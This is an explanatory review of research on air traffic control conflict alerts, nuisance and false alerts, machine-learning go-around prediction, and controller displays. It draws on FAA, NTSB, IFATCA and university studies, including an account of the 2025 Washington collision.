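The FAA has tried to measure this trade-off for terminal airspace, where the standard look-ahead time is 40 seconds. A 2018 field study suggested that 30 or 35 seconds might reduce nuisance alerts without compromising safety. The FAA's *Getting the Timing Right on CAs* reports that the agency then ran an eight-week human-in-the-loop simulation with controllers from several facilities. The controllers knew that the test concerned conflict alerts but not which look-ahead time each run used, so their expectations could not favour one setting.

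The FAA promised the findings for the first half of 2024, but no published results could be found as of December 2026. Terminal alerts already leave little time. If the software still waited for two radar scans, a 30-second look-ahead would give the controller 22 seconds' warning with an airport radar and 6 with a long-range one. In the en route studies, the average response took 24 to 29 seconds. Terminal controllers and pilots may well react faster, and aircraft near airports fly more slowly and turn more tightly, so the en route figures don't show whether that warning would be enough. A simulation with terminal controllers could show this if it recorded how close the aircraft came as well as how many alerts disappeared.

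### Advice before or after the controller has a plan

The timing of advice raises a different difficulty from the timing of a warning, because a warning only signals a problem, while advice proposes what to do about it. If advice appears before the controller has a plan, the controller may anchor on it and look less hard for something better, but if it appears afterwards it may have no effect.

The advisory simulations support the second possibility. When use was optional, the controllers solved the conflict first and read the suggestion afterwards if they had time. They told the researchers that they sometimes followed it only to see what it would do. In 1992, when they were told to comment on every alert, they still did not comment on 371 of the 1,411. In 108 other cases they noted the suggestion without judging it, sometimes because they preferred their own solution. Of the 193 suggestions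 counted as acceptable, 21 matched a manoeuvre that the controller had issued just before the advice appeared, or just afterwards without showing any sign of having read it.

The controllers also had reasons other than timing. Six of the eight said they would not use the program because it was unreliable, and another did not want to look away from the aircraft to read a list. Some also worried that a different suggestion would make them doubt their own solution. They had little experience with the program, and controllers who had learned to trust it might read its advice sooner.

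Neither simulation tested anchoring, which would require showing the same conflict to different controllers with early, late or no advice and comparing their solutions. The 1992 data do show the harm anchoring could do. Controllers judged about a quarter of the suggestions (65 of 258) unacceptable, mostly because the turn was too small or would cause a conflict with a neighbouring aircraft. A hurried controller who followed such advice without checking would have made things worse or lost time.

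### Predicting aborted landings

SafeOPS, a European research project, tested how the timing of a warning matters when a learned model predicts go-arounds, in which pilots abandon a landing and climb away. Go-arounds are routine but rare, at about three in every 1,000 approaches. They can cause trouble when a controller uses one runway for both landings and take-offs and has just cleared an aircraft to depart ahead of the one that goes around. Both aircraft are then climbing close together, and their published routes may cross.

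In *Time in Advance Go-Around Predictions for Decision Support in Air Traffic Management*, Hernández, Beller and colleagues (2022) trained separate models for Munich and Frankfurt on nearly two years of flight tracks and weather reports. Each model combines many small decision trees and uses features such as speed, descent rate and distance from the runway's centreline. The team measured precision, the share of go-around predictions that are correct, and recall, the share of all go-arounds that the model predicts. Precision at Frankfurt fell only from 91% at 2 miles from the runway to 88% at 8 miles, but recall fell from 63% to 24%. At Munich, recall fell from 54% to 6%. The models therefore missed more go-arounds when predicting from further out, but the go-around predictions they did make were not much less accurate.

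The SafeOPS team chose this balance so that controllers could treat a predicted go-around as almost certain, even though this meant missing most go-arounds. Hernández and colleagues describe an earlier model for Zurich with the opposite balance. It predicted half of the go-arounds, but only 2% of its go-around predictions were correct.

*Evaluating the Operational Impact of Tactics Enabled by an AI-Based Decision Support* (Beller, Özer and colleagues, 2023) describes workshops held with five controllers to find out what they would do with the predictions. The controllers saw a simple radar picture with one aircraft waiting to depart and one about to land. The researchers scripted the predictions, so every controller saw both correct and false ones. In the go-around runs, the arriving aircraft flew at 135 knots and broke off its landing 0.9 miles from the runway.

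The table combines the controllers' responses with the model's updated results for Munich, where about 28 in 10,000 approaches end in a go-around. The warning times follow from the simulated speed.

| Distance from runway at prediction | Warning before the go-around | Correct predictions per 10,000 approaches | False predictions per 10,000 approaches | What the controllers did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
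| 2 miles | 29 seconds | 9.7 | 1.3 | The same as without a prediction |
| 4 miles | 83 seconds | 6.0 | 0.9 | Held the departure on the runway and sent the arrival around |
| 6 miles | 136 seconds | 2.2 | 0.2 | Kept the departure off the runway and cleared the arrival to land |

The model predicts best at 2 miles, but its predictions are least useful there because the controller has already cleared the other aircraft for take-off. Without a prediction, the two aircraft came within 1.9 miles of each other while less than 300 metres apart in height, which breaks the 3-mile minimum. A warning at 2 miles made no real difference. With a correct prediction at 4 or 6 miles, the aircraft stayed more than 1,000 metres apart in height whenever they were within 3 miles of each other. The controllers also had less to do at the critical moment, making one instruction or call instead of three once both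 aircraft were airborne.

These gains come with a loss of capacity. At 6 miles, the departing aircraft lost its gap between the arrivals whether the prediction was right or wrong. At 4 miles, a false prediction made the controller send around an aircraft that would otherwise have landed. Beller and colleagues do not say how many such losses would be acceptable in exchange for a safer go-around. Their results come from one traffic situation with fixed aircraft weights and speeds, and they did not simulate go-arounds that the model misses. They assumed that controllers would handle these as they do today, which may not hold if controllers come to assume that an aircraft will land whenever the model does not predict a go-around. A follow-up, *Subset Simulation Based Operational Risk Assessment of Procedures for Go-Around Handling* (Beller, Özer and colleagues, 2024), presents a method for assessing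 the risk of the new procedures in more cases than people can simulate by hand.

The nine controllers Humm and Abate interviewed wanted to know about a go-around as early as possible but did not want to watch a changing percentage. Humm and Abate advise accepting somewhat later alerts in exchange for accuracy, and displaying only go-arounds that are very likely. A cautious alternative is to detect go-arounds instead of predicting them. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a rule-based system, in service since about 2015, that alerts the controller when an aircraft within 4.5 miles of the runway leaves the normal approach path. Its rules are easy to explain, but it cannot alert the controller until the aircraft deviates, and by then another aircraft may already be rolling for takeoff.

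False predictions at 4 miles would also be hard to count in service. The controller would order a go-around because of the prediction, which would then look correct in the records. To learn how often the model was wrong, the operator would have to run it for a time without showing its predictions to controllers.

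## Do frequent unneeded alerts make controllers ignore real ones?

A controller who hears many unneeded alerts may learn to discount all of them, and so respond late to a real one or not at all. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. *ATC Signaling Systems* (Ruskin, Rice and Corvin, 2020) defines a closely related term, alarm fatigue, as slower or less frequent responses caused by exposure to too many alarms.

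If frequent unneeded alerts make controllers ignore real ones, controllers should respond to real alerts more slowly or less often where unneeded alerts are more common. A high share of unanswered alerts does not by itself show this, because even a perfectly attentive controller would leave most alerts unanswered if most needed no answer. The most direct evidence comes from recordings of older, rule-based alerts in daily use.

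### What controllers did when the alert sounded

In early 2006, two aircraft collided in flight and another nearly hit an antenna. In both cases, the US controllers seemed not to have seen, heard or properly responded to an alert. That June, FAA managers asked for a study of how and when alerts reach controllers. In July, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended that the FAA redesign its alerts. The NTSB cited 11 investigations since 2002 in which controllers had missed an alert or had not taken appropriate action.

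The study that followed, *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), examined how controllers respond to alerts in ordinary work. The researchers matched 607 conflict alerts with voice recordings from five en route centres and more than a dozen terminal facilities. They counted any radio call or call to another controller that addressed the situation as a response, even if it came before the alert.

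| | En route | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict alerts matched with recordings | 231 | 376 |
| Alerts with at least one response | 87 (38%) | 209 (56%) |
| Alerts with no response | 144 (62%) | 167 (44%) |

Controllers did not respond to just over half of the alerts (311 of 607). None of them led to an operational error, the FAA's term at the time for a loss of separation that air traffic control was responsible for preventing. The team checked a larger set of 1,573 conflict alerts against the FAA's error database and found no operational errors there either.

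Controllers had several good reasons to stay silent. Special arrangements covered 52% of the aircraft in en route alerts and 43% in terminal alerts. These aircraft included military jets in reserved airspace, training flights practising missed approaches, and helicopters on agreed paths. Military aircraft flying in formation can keep an alert active for much of their flight. In other cases the controller had probably judged that the pair would pass safely, or the pilot was still talking to the previous sector. The controller may also have missed the alert, but the recordings don't show whether the silence was deliberate.

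Some alerts ended before the controller and crew could have acted on them. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that a controller and crew need at least 20 seconds to recognise an alert, agree on an action and begin it. In en route airspace, 31% of conflict alerts lasted only one radar update, or 12 seconds at most. In terminal airspace, 36% lasted 15 seconds or less. In these cases, either the controller had already acted or the problem had gone away without action.

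Of the 394 aircraft that received a response from controllers, 67% received the first one before the alert sounded. More than 90% received a traffic advisory, which tells the pilot where the other aircraft is, but only about a third received an instruction to change course, height or speed. An advisory has little downside, while a new heading may create another conflict for the controller to solve.

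When controllers first responded after the alert, the median delay was 78 seconds for an advisory and 88 seconds for an instruction. Allendoerfer and colleagues think controllers were waiting to see how the situation developed, and the absence of operational errors supports this explanation, though a sceptic could see the delays as a sign of desensitisation. In three cases, the first response was an instruction plainly aimed at the conflict, and the median delay was 4 seconds, but that is too few cases to establish a pattern.

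The study found no operational errors in 1,573 alerts, but the true rate could still be as high as about one in 500, if the alerts were independent of one another. The NTSB's 11 investigations found failures because they began with accidents, whereas the FAA team sampled ordinary traffic. Both results are consistent with controllers seldom missing an alert that matters, but with occasionally severe consequences when they do.

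### How the nuisance estimates arise

Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of en route and 44% of terminal conflict alerts were unnecessary. These are the shares of alerts that drew no response in their 2007 study. The researchers reasoned that an alert was unnecessary if the controller did nothing and no operational error followed. The 2008 paper therefore does not independently confirm the 2007 figures.

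This definition of a nuisance alert also covers false alerts. It can even include an alert a controller never noticed, as long as the aircraft stayed apart anyway.

The 2007 study also gives a higher estimate, of up to 87% en route and 81% in terminal airspace, which includes alerts that sounded after the controller had already responded. En route, 62% of alerts drew no response. If controllers had acted beforehand in 67% of the remaining 38%, another 25% of all alerts were redundant, for a total of about 87%. The same calculation gives about 81% for terminal alerts.

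The higher figure probably overstates how many alerts were useless, because the calculation counts an alert as redundant whenever the controller's first response came earlier. A controller who has told a pilot about another aircraft may still benefit from a reminder to check that the pilot can see it. In the 2007 data, controllers followed up an advisory with a repeat or a further check for 133 aircraft. For 56 of these aircraft, the first follow-up came after the alert, and the alert may have prompted some of those follow-ups.

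Allendoerfer and colleagues wanted the FAA to make reducing nuisance alerts a top priority. They warned that the high rate may desensitise controllers, but their evidence came from other fields. In one hospital study they cite, anaesthetists responded to only 3.4% of the alarms in operating rooms. They also cite research suggesting that people do better without an automated aid once its reliability falls below 70%, and argue that the conflict alert is well below this level. The comparison is inexact, because an alert for a conflict that the controller has already solved is redundant but not wrong. Their own recordings show how often controllers responded, but can't show whether fewer nuisance alerts would have changed their responses.

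### A direct test of the cry-wolf effect

To test the hypothesis, researchers have to separate true alerts from false ones and compare places where false alerts are common with places where they are less common. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, 2009) did this with radar tracks from five US facilities. For each of 497 alerts, they determined whether it was true or false, whether an aircraft changed its path in response, how long this took, and whether the aircraft lost separation.

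In this study, 47% of the alerts were false. Facilities with higher false-alert rates did not have more missed or delayed responses to true alerts, or more losses of separation. As in the FAA study, controllers often acted before the alert sounded.

A longer article by the same group in *Human Factors* covers 495 alerts, 45% of them false. It reports that centres with more false alerts also had more non-responses. This does not by itself show a cry-wolf effect, because a false alert seldom needs a response. A centre with more false alerts will therefore have more non-responses even if its controllers treat every real conflict in the same way.

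Suppose two centres each have 100 alerts, and controllers at both change an aircraft's path after 90% of true alerts and 10% of false ones. If 30 alerts are false at the first centre, it will have 34 non-responses (7 to true alerts and 27 to false ones). If 60 are false at the second, it will have 58 (4 to true alerts and 54 to false ones). The second centre has more non-responses because more of its alerts are false, but its controllers are just as likely to act on a true alert. A cry-wolf effect would lower the 90% response rate to true alerts, and Wickens and colleagues found no sign of that.

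The FAA study's finding that controllers do not need most alerts is therefore compatible with the Wickens study, which found no evidence that unneeded alerts make controllers neglect the ones they do need. The studies' nuisance and false-alert rates also measure different things. An alert for a real conflict that the controller had already begun to solve counts as true in the Wickens study but as unneeded in the FAA's higher estimate.

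Each design also has limits. Voice recordings include advisories and checks that leave no trace on radar, but they do not show what the controller had noticed. Radar tracks show whether an aircraft turned, but not whether the alert was the reason. Neither source records what a controller thought on hearing the alert. Researchers could pause a simulation and ask, but the controllers would know that they were being watched and that nobody could be hurt.

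The comparison between facilities is weak evidence for the absence of an effect. With each facility counted as one data point, a correlation across five facilities must reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Facilities also differ in traffic and staffing, which may hide a difference in how controllers treat alerts. All five produced false alerts, so the study could not show how their controllers would have responded if false alerts had always been rare. The comparison does count against a strong cry-wolf effect in en route centres, but we can infer little from it about airport towers, where controllers move around, look out of the window and rely more on sound.

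Ruskin and colleagues attribute the result to controllers' professionalism and constant engagement with the traffic. They also cite the Wickens group's suggestion that false alerts may sometimes improve situation awareness, though nobody has shown this for conflict alerts. The reason would presumably be that each false alert makes the controller look again at a pair of aircraft.

### An alert that was almost always wrong

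*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, by Diack, Blundell and Li, describes a more extreme case in West Africa. It examines all 315 conflict alerts that a system recorded in the region's upper airspace between January and November 2023. Three experienced controllers checked each alert and found that 313 (99.4%) were false. The system produced only about one alert a day, so the problem was the alerts' inaccuracy rather than their frequency.

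In 229 cases the system treated one aircraft as two. It failed to combine the aircraft's radar position with the position from its satellite-based broadcasts, and warned that the aircraft was about to hit its own duplicate. Another 29 alerts involved two such duplicates and no real aircraft. The remaining 57 involved two real aircraft, but 55 of these pairs had enough separation. Diack and colleagues trace these alerts to controllers who closed an aircraft's flight record shortly before the aircraft left their airspace, probably to reduce their workload.

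The researchers also surveyed 26 controllers about the false alerts. Nineteen said the alerts increased their workload, and ten said the alerts reduced their situation awareness. Asked what they usually did, 19 said they analysed the alert before acknowledging it, while seven said they inhibited it because false alerts were so frequent.

Those seven answers are the clearest report of cry-wolf behaviour in any of the field studies. But they are self-reports, and the log contains only two valid alerts to check them against. No incident followed a false or missed alert during the 11 months. The controllers also had other tools that worked well, including a conflict probe that warned them earlier, so ignoring this alert may have done little harm.

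A duplicate track is also easy to recognise, since the controller sees two labels for the same flight. False alerts between two real aircraft look like true ones, so they are harder to dismiss. The West African results therefore show that some controllers stop checking an alert that is nearly always wrong, but they don't show how controllers would treat one that is wrong half the time.

### Trusting an alert's silence

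Cry-wolf behaviour is about how people respond when an alert sounds. A separate danger is that a controller takes the absence of an alert to mean there is no conflict. Ruskin and colleagues distinguish the two using the psychologist Joachim Meyer's terms. Compliance means acting when the system gives a signal, and reliance means not acting unless it does. False alerts mainly threaten compliance, while a conflict that goes undetected is most dangerous to someone who relies on the system.

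Reducing false alerts may lead controllers to trust the system more and search less carefully for conflicts themselves, even if engineers do it by improving predictions rather than by accepting more missed conflicts. Allendoerfer and colleagues did not think controllers relied too much on the alerts in use in 2007, but they expected this might change as the software improved.

Metzger and Parasuraman, in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, had experienced controllers use an automated aid that pointed out conflicts. The test simulated "free flight", a proposal for pilots to choose more of their own routes and share responsibility for separation. When the aid was imperfect, the controllers were better at detecting a particular conflict without it than with it. The problem here was too much trust in the aid, which is the reverse of the cry-wolf effect.

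Ruskin and colleagues report that false alarms and misses each seriously worsened controllers' performance in 2010 experiments by Rovira and Parasuraman. Which error is worse may depend on the task. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, an experiment with cockpit traffic displays, found that a system with four false alarms for every miss improved people's accuracy and their performance on a second task. This supports accepting some extra false alarms to avoid misses, but pilots watching for traffic around one aircraft do a different job from controllers watching a whole sector.

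Unreliable advice can still be useful if people know how to treat it. The FAA tested this with a conflict probe in *Separation management human-in-the-loop simulation* (Willems, Masalonis and colleagues, 2016). Eight controllers each completed 12 sessions. The researchers varied the radar noise, the prediction method and whether the probe appeared only for the radar associate, who helps with planning, or also on the main radar display.

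The team had intended to vary two settings that determine which predicted conflicts trigger an alert and when, but technical problems kept both the same throughout. As a result, the controllers worked with an unreliable conflict probe more often than planned. They used it anyway, but only when it was on the main radar display, where it improved their performance. With the older prediction method, they saw many yellow alerts, which mark less serious cases, and found them a nuisance and a distraction. They still wanted some information about aircraft that would come close to losing separation.

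This is evidence that controllers do not simply abandon an aid that is often wrong. It does not show how reliable the aid must be, because the settings meant to test this never changed. A probe also gives controllers several minutes to check a prediction, while a conflict alert may give them less than one, so they may tolerate errors from a probe that would cause trouble with an alert.

### When a facility switches the alert off

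A facility can also react to nuisance alerts by removing them for everyone. An NTSB investigation in the 1990s found that someone at an FAA facility had muffled the speaker of the low-altitude alarm with paper and masking tape. Studies that start with recorded alerts cannot detect the consequences of removing an alert, since an alert that is off leaves no record.

*Deactivation of Safety Nets* (2024), from the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA), describes more recent cases. At a South American air traffic service, the general alarm sounded like a ringing telephone, and staff turned off the sound because it would have rung all day. At a European approach unit, staff switched off the conflict alert because technicians could not adjust it to the unit's different separation minimums.

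IFATCA wants fewer nuisance alerts but also wants conflict alerts to stay on. Its policy already calls for every surveillance-based system to have a conflict alert with adjustable settings, and for each unit to have filters suited to its own airspace and procedures. It also wants controllers to help decide which alerts count as nuisances. *Deactivation of Safety Nets* (2025), a revised paper for its Abu Dhabi conference, proposed replacing the advice that "safety tools should not be deactivated" with a firmer rule that safety nets "shall not be deactivated", with exceptions for maintenance, system changes and configuration faults.

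IFATCA blames some nuisance alerts on facilities that set the conflict alert to warn earlier so that it also helps controllers maintain separation. The alert then sounds for situations controllers are already managing, and they want to turn it off. IFATCA accepts that one system can serve both purposes if controllers can tell the two kinds of alert apart.

One of its examples also suggests that some facilities have come to rely on the alert. In a European country where engineers sometimes switch the alert off, controllers reduce the flow of traffic until it returns. The precaution is sensible, but it fits poorly with EUROCONTROL's principle that a sector's capacity should not depend on the alert.

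### The Washington collision

On the night of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with PSA Airlines Flight 5342, a regional jet about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The tower's conflict alert, a conventional rule-based system that did not use AI, had sounded less than half a minute before the collision.

The NTSB found that the tower often received arrivals closer together than it had requested. That night, one controller was handling both the airport's local traffic and the helicopters, on separate radio frequencies. To make room for departures, he was asking some arriving pilots to land on runway 33 instead of runway 1, and Flight 5342 had agreed. The helicopter was following a route along the Potomac River that crossed the approach to runway 33.

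The controller had already told the helicopter crew about the jet. The crew had asked for and received approval for visual separation, which made them responsible for watching the jet and keeping clear of it. The NTSB thinks the helicopter's instructor pilot had probably developed a habit, common among local helicopter crews, of answering such advisories before finding the other aircraft. The controller therefore had reason to believe the crew could see the jet, even though they may not have identified it.

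The table shows the final seconds. The alert time is approximate, and is the time of the controller's question plus his response time.

| Time before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 seconds | The conflict alert activates while the controller is finishing a transmission to another helicopter. |
| About 20 seconds | After that helicopter replies, the controller asks the Black Hawk crew whether they have the jet in sight. |
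| 19 seconds | The jet's collision avoidance equipment warns its pilots of nearby traffic but does not tell them to manoeuvre. |
| 17 seconds | The controller tells the Black Hawk to pass behind the jet. Someone on the helicopter presses a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds, which blocks much of the instruction. |
| A few seconds later | The controller approves visual separation. |
| About 1 second | The jet's pilots see the helicopter and pull up. |

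The controller did not ignore the alert. He responded about six seconds after it activated, and the NTSB attributes the short delay to his exchange with the other helicopter. His first response was a question, and the crew never received the instruction to pass behind the jet. The alert could not show him that they had missed the instruction or that they might be watching the wrong lights.

The alert gave the controller little help in judging how serious the conflict was. The system detects conflicts in three ways: one projects straight paths, another allows for manoeuvres, and the third checks how close the aircraft already are. Whichever method detects the conflict, the controller hears the same sound and sees the same flashing "CA" and the same red entry in a list. He has to work out from the rest of the display whether the aircraft will pass safely or are seconds from colliding.

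Controllers at the tower told investigators they often heard conflict alerts, including for aircraft on diverging paths and for conflicts they had already acted on. In the 30 minutes before the accident, the alert could be heard in the background of 18 of the controller's transmissions. One alert can continue through several transmissions, so these may not have been 18 separate alerts.

The NTSB cites the FAA's 2007 study, including its estimate that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts were nuisances and its warning about desensitisation. It does not conclude that alert fatigue caused the accident or slowed this controller's response. Its finding about the alert is that clearer cues about severity would reduce the mental effort of judging alerts and would probably speed up reactions to the most critical ones. Its findings on why the aircraft came so close concern the route design and the tower's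 dependence on pilots to see and avoid each other, which it judged an unacceptable risk.

The accident also shows a weakness in how the 2007 study counted nuisance alerts. The controller had told the helicopter crew about the jet before the alert sounded. If the helicopter had passed safely behind the jet, the alert would have counted as redundant under the study's higher estimate, even though it came when the crew may not have known where the jet was. A controller's earlier response does not mean the danger is over, particularly when it leaves a pilot to avoid the other aircraft.

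In February 2026 the NTSB (2026) recommended that the FAA develop "more salient and meaningful alerts" that reflect the severity of the conflict (A-26-20) and train controllers to use them (A-26-21). An FAA manager had told investigators that improved software could already give each of the three detection methods its own colour or sound.

A faster reaction alone would have gained the Washington controller only a few seconds. A graded alert might have helped more if it had led him to order an immediate turn or climb instead of first asking whether the crew could see the jet, but the NTSB does not claim it would have. Testing this would require a simulation in which controllers who have already approved visual separation receive either the present alert or a graded one. Researchers would record what the controllers tell the pilots and how soon they say it.

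## Why can a display of predictions confuse the controller?

A richer display than the one in the Washington tower could show how soon two aircraft will lose separation and which turns would prevent it. But each added prediction gives the controller more to read, and some ways of displaying predictions mislead people. The evidence comes from simulations and design studies, mostly of displays that calculate conflicts using geometry instead of machine learning.

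### Six ways a picture can mislead

Clutter on a display can hide the traffic that matters most to the controller. *Design and Evaluation Study of Visual Analytics Decision Support Tools* (Zohrevandi, Westin and colleagues, 2022) describes an early prototype from Linköping University in Sweden that plotted aircraft in conflict by altitude and by the time left until they lose separation. When several pairs were close to losing separation, their symbols crowded together in one part of the plot, at the moment when the controller most needed to compare them. The designers noticed this in a pilot study but did not measure its effect. The paper also cites an experiment by Beernink and colleagues in which adding information to a display increased controllers' workload.

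A prediction can also look more certain than it is. Suppose a display draws two aircraft's paths for the next ten minutes as thin lines that end 6 miles apart. As calculated earlier, a 2-degree error in one aircraft's course shifts its position by about 2.8 miles after ten minutes, so the real gap could be little more than 3 miles. Each line looks the same along its whole length, so the display doesn't show that the prediction becomes less certain with time. This concern is a judgement based on the geometry, and the Linköping experiments could not test it because their simulated aircraft flew exactly as predicted, without wind.

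Colours may already mean something else to the controller. In the Linköping team's illustration of a later display, a pair of aircraft that will lose separation in 6 minutes is cyan, while a pair with 15 minutes left is red. The colours are there only to distinguish the pairs, not to show urgency, but a controller used to red alerts might look at the less urgent pair first. That risk too is a judgement, since the team did not compare colour schemes.

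Highlighting some aircraft makes the others easier to overlook. If a display dims every aircraft the software classifies as irrelevant, a relevant aircraft dimmed by mistake is harder to see than it would be without highlighting. A Delft study described below counted how often such a filter makes this mistake, but not how often people then miss the aircraft.

Overlaid plans can be hard to tell apart. In one Linköping example, a controller considers solving a conflict by sending an aircraft to 34,000 feet. Coloured curves show the aircraft's present paths, and a grey curve shows the new conflict that the climb would cause with a third aircraft. The controller has to remember that the grey conflict does not exist yet. Nobody measured how often people confuse the present situation with the planned one. The pilot study did show that an accidental click on a symbol could have unintended effects,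 and the later displays apply a change only after the controller presses a confirmation button.

Finally, a display may leave the controller to add, rotate or time things mentally. Suppose one data block shows an aircraft descending through 30,000 feet at 2,000 feet a minute, and another shows one climbing through 20,000 feet at 1,500. The controller has to work out that they will be at the same height in a little under three minutes, and where each will be on the map at that point. Researchers have measured this problem more thoroughly than the other five, by giving people the same traffic on displays that require different amounts of this mental work.

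### How a solution-space display works

A solution-space display shows which headings, speeds or routes would cause a conflict and which would not. It comes from ecological interface design. *Real-Time Visual Analytics Interfaces to Strengthen Human-Automation Collaboration* (Zohrevandi, 2022) traces this approach to work by Rasmussen and Vicente in 1989. "Ecology" means the operator's working environment. Designers analyse the limits this environment sets for anyone doing the job, such as the separation minimum and the way aircraft move, and then make those limits visible. The operator can use any strategy that stays within them.

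*Solution space path planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) compares three such displays and describes how to compute the forbidden headings. Its method applies to the worked encounter, in which an eastbound and a northbound aircraft, both flying at 480 knots, will pass 2.8 miles apart. Suppose the controller selects the eastbound aircraft, whose heading is 090 because headings are measured clockwise from north.

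At the start, the northbound aircraft is 53.8 miles from the eastbound one, on a bearing of 132 degrees. The software draws a circle with a radius of 5 miles around the northbound aircraft, and two lines from the eastbound aircraft that just touch the circle. The lines form a wedge that extends arcsin(5/53.8), or 5.3 degrees, to either side of the bearing. If the eastbound aircraft's motion relative to the northbound one points into this wedge, the two will come within 5 miles of each other.

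But a controller assigns headings and speeds over the ground, not relative motion, so the software adds the northbound aircraft's velocity, which moves the tip of the wedge 8 miles a minute to the north. It draws the result on a diagram centred on the eastbound aircraft. A point's direction from the centre represents a heading, and its distance from the centre represents a speed. Every point inside the shifted wedge is a heading and speed that would cause a conflict. The display shows only the part of the wedge between the aircraft's lowest and highest speeds, and colours it red.

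The line for the aircraft's current heading and speed ends inside the red area, so the controller can see that there is a conflict. At 480 knots, the red area covers headings from about 073 to 095, so the aircraft could avoid the conflict by turning 5 degrees right or 17 degrees left. It could also stay on its present heading and slow to just below 443 knots. Speeding up would work only above 645 knots, which is too fast for an airliner and so lies outside the diagram.

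The red area grows as the aircraft get closer.

| Time until separation falls below 5 miles | Forbidden headings at 480 knots | Smallest right turn that avoids a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 263 seconds | 073 to 095 | 5 degrees |
| 120 seconds | 057 to 099 | 10 degrees |
| 40 seconds | 014 to 112 | 22 degrees |

These figures assume that the aircraft turns instantly. If we allow for the time an airliner takes to turn, the last figure becomes about 30 degrees, as in the earlier calculation of response times.

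This kind of display is called a solution space diagram. The Highly Interactive Problem Solver, or HIPS, draws the same conflict on the map instead. For each heading, the software calculates when separation would fall below 5 miles and when it would recover, and colours the track between those two points red. On the present heading, the red stretch would run from about 35 to 41 miles ahead of the aircraft.

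The third display, the travel space representation, marks where the controller could place one extra waypoint. Suppose the aircraft must reach a point 80 miles ahead and may arrive up to a minute late. It can then fly at most 8 extra miles, so the waypoint must lie inside an ellipse that reaches about 18 miles to either side of the direct route. A waypoint in a red area of the ellipse would cause a conflict.

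Red therefore stands for a combination of heading and speed on the first display, a stretch of track on the second and an unsuitable waypoint on the third. A controller who moved between the displays could easily misread one.

Such displays are now used outside experiments. In 2024 the Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre introduced one based on the same principle as the solution space diagram.

### Dense traffic, altitude and time

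Each nearby aircraft adds its own forbidden area. Suppose a third aircraft is at the same level, 80 miles east and 8 miles south of the eastbound one, flying west at 480 knots. It will pass 8 miles away if neither aircraft turns, so it is not part of the conflict. But it rules out headings from about 094 to 109, and this range joins the one already shown in red. The eastbound aircraft now has to turn at least 17 degrees left or 19 right. The merged area shows that a 5-degree right turn no longer works, but the controller can't tell from its outline which aircraft is in the way. With ten neighbours, the diagram may contain little except overlapping red areas.

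Altitude is harder to add because the diagram already uses both dimensions. Zohrevandi and colleagues report that earlier versions with altitude showed only the neighbouring flight levels, appeared only on request, and left out rates of climb and descent. This is a serious gap, because controllers find conflicts between climbing and descending aircraft the hardest to solve. They also often prefer to change an aircraft's level, since this takes the least monitoring afterwards.

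The diagram also doesn't directly show how much time is left. A wide red area suggests the other aircraft is near, but the width also depends on both aircraft's speeds and directions. HIPS is a better guide because it marks how far along the track the conflict begins, though the controller still has to convert this distance into minutes.

### One conflict drawn in two ways

Ecological interface design specifies which limits to show but gives little guidance on how to draw them. In *How Do Visualization Choices Affect Human Decision-Making?*, Lyu, Borst and colleagues (2025) at Delft University of Technology tested whether the way they are drawn affects decisions. They compared HIPS with the solution space diagram in a human-in-the-loop simulation with light and heavy traffic. Both displays are based on the same control problem, so they differed mainly in how they represented it.

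People responded faster with HIPS, gave fewer commands and left smaller safety margins, particularly in light traffic. Their actions varied more with the solution space diagram, but they rated it more favourably. A centre that chose its display based on users' preferences would therefore have picked the one with slower responses.

Whether HIPS was better overall depends on how one views the smaller margins. They save fuel and time if aircraft fly as predicted, but leave less room for error if the aircraft do not. Lyu and colleagues suggest that in highly complex traffic, people's ability to adapt how they make decisions may matter more than any particular visual element.

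### The Linköping clock

The Linköping team designed two displays to show what a radar screen leaves out, and tested them with 14 licensed controllers averaging nearly 20 years' experience. Both displays are round and sit beside the normal radar screen. Each aircraft in conflict has a symbol showing which headings and rates of climb or descent would resolve the conflict.

The first display shows time as a clock does. A line sweeps towards the three o'clock position, which marks when the aircraft will lose separation, and an aircraft's distance from the centre shows its altitude. The second display swaps the two measures, so aircraft move outwards as time runs out and their angle shows their altitude. Seven controllers used each display. All 14 also used a conventional one, which showed the conflicts on a plot of time and distance but no solutions.

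The controllers first answered ten questions about still traffic pictures, such as which flight level two aircraft would lose separation at. In *Exploring Effects of Ecological Visual Analytics Interfaces on Experts' and Novices' Decision-Making*, Zohrevandi, Westin and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with 45 university students who knew nothing about air traffic control, but excluded seven for being unusually slow, which left 38. The table gives the medians.

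| | Controllers, new display | Controllers, conventional display | Students, new display | Students, conventional display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock display: total time | 262 seconds | 547 seconds | 289 seconds | 457 seconds |
| Clock display: wrong answers | 0 | 4 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Outward display: total time | 453 seconds | 652 seconds | 265 seconds | 498 seconds |
| Outward display: wrong answers | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

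All the differences between the new and conventional displays were statistically significant except the controllers' time on the outward display. The conventional displays were better for some questions. Controllers found the most urgent conflict faster on the conventional plot, and students could tell more easily from the radar screen whether two aircraft were meeting head-on or one was catching up with the other.

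In the second part, participants resolved five conflicts among 10 or 17 aircraft. With the new displays, controllers turned to the most urgent conflict after a median of 5 to 7 seconds instead of 18 to 22. But despite their better understanding, they did not resolve conflicts significantly faster, and their choice of solutions and workload ratings did not differ significantly either. Students, who also understood more with the new displays, did finish faster, but their workload ratings did not change.

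Zohrevandi and colleagues conclude from the controllers' results that the displays added no workload. But with seven people per display, the experiment could have missed a moderate increase. Participants also worked on their own computers because of the pandemic, so nobody could watch them.

The two new displays showed the same information, so comparing them is the clearest test of how the way information is drawn affects decisions. Controllers resolved conflicts in order of urgency with the clock display, but four of the seven did not with the outward display. Three of those four had done so on the conventional display. Of the 18 students who used the outward display, six departed from the order of urgency, compared with one on the conventional display.

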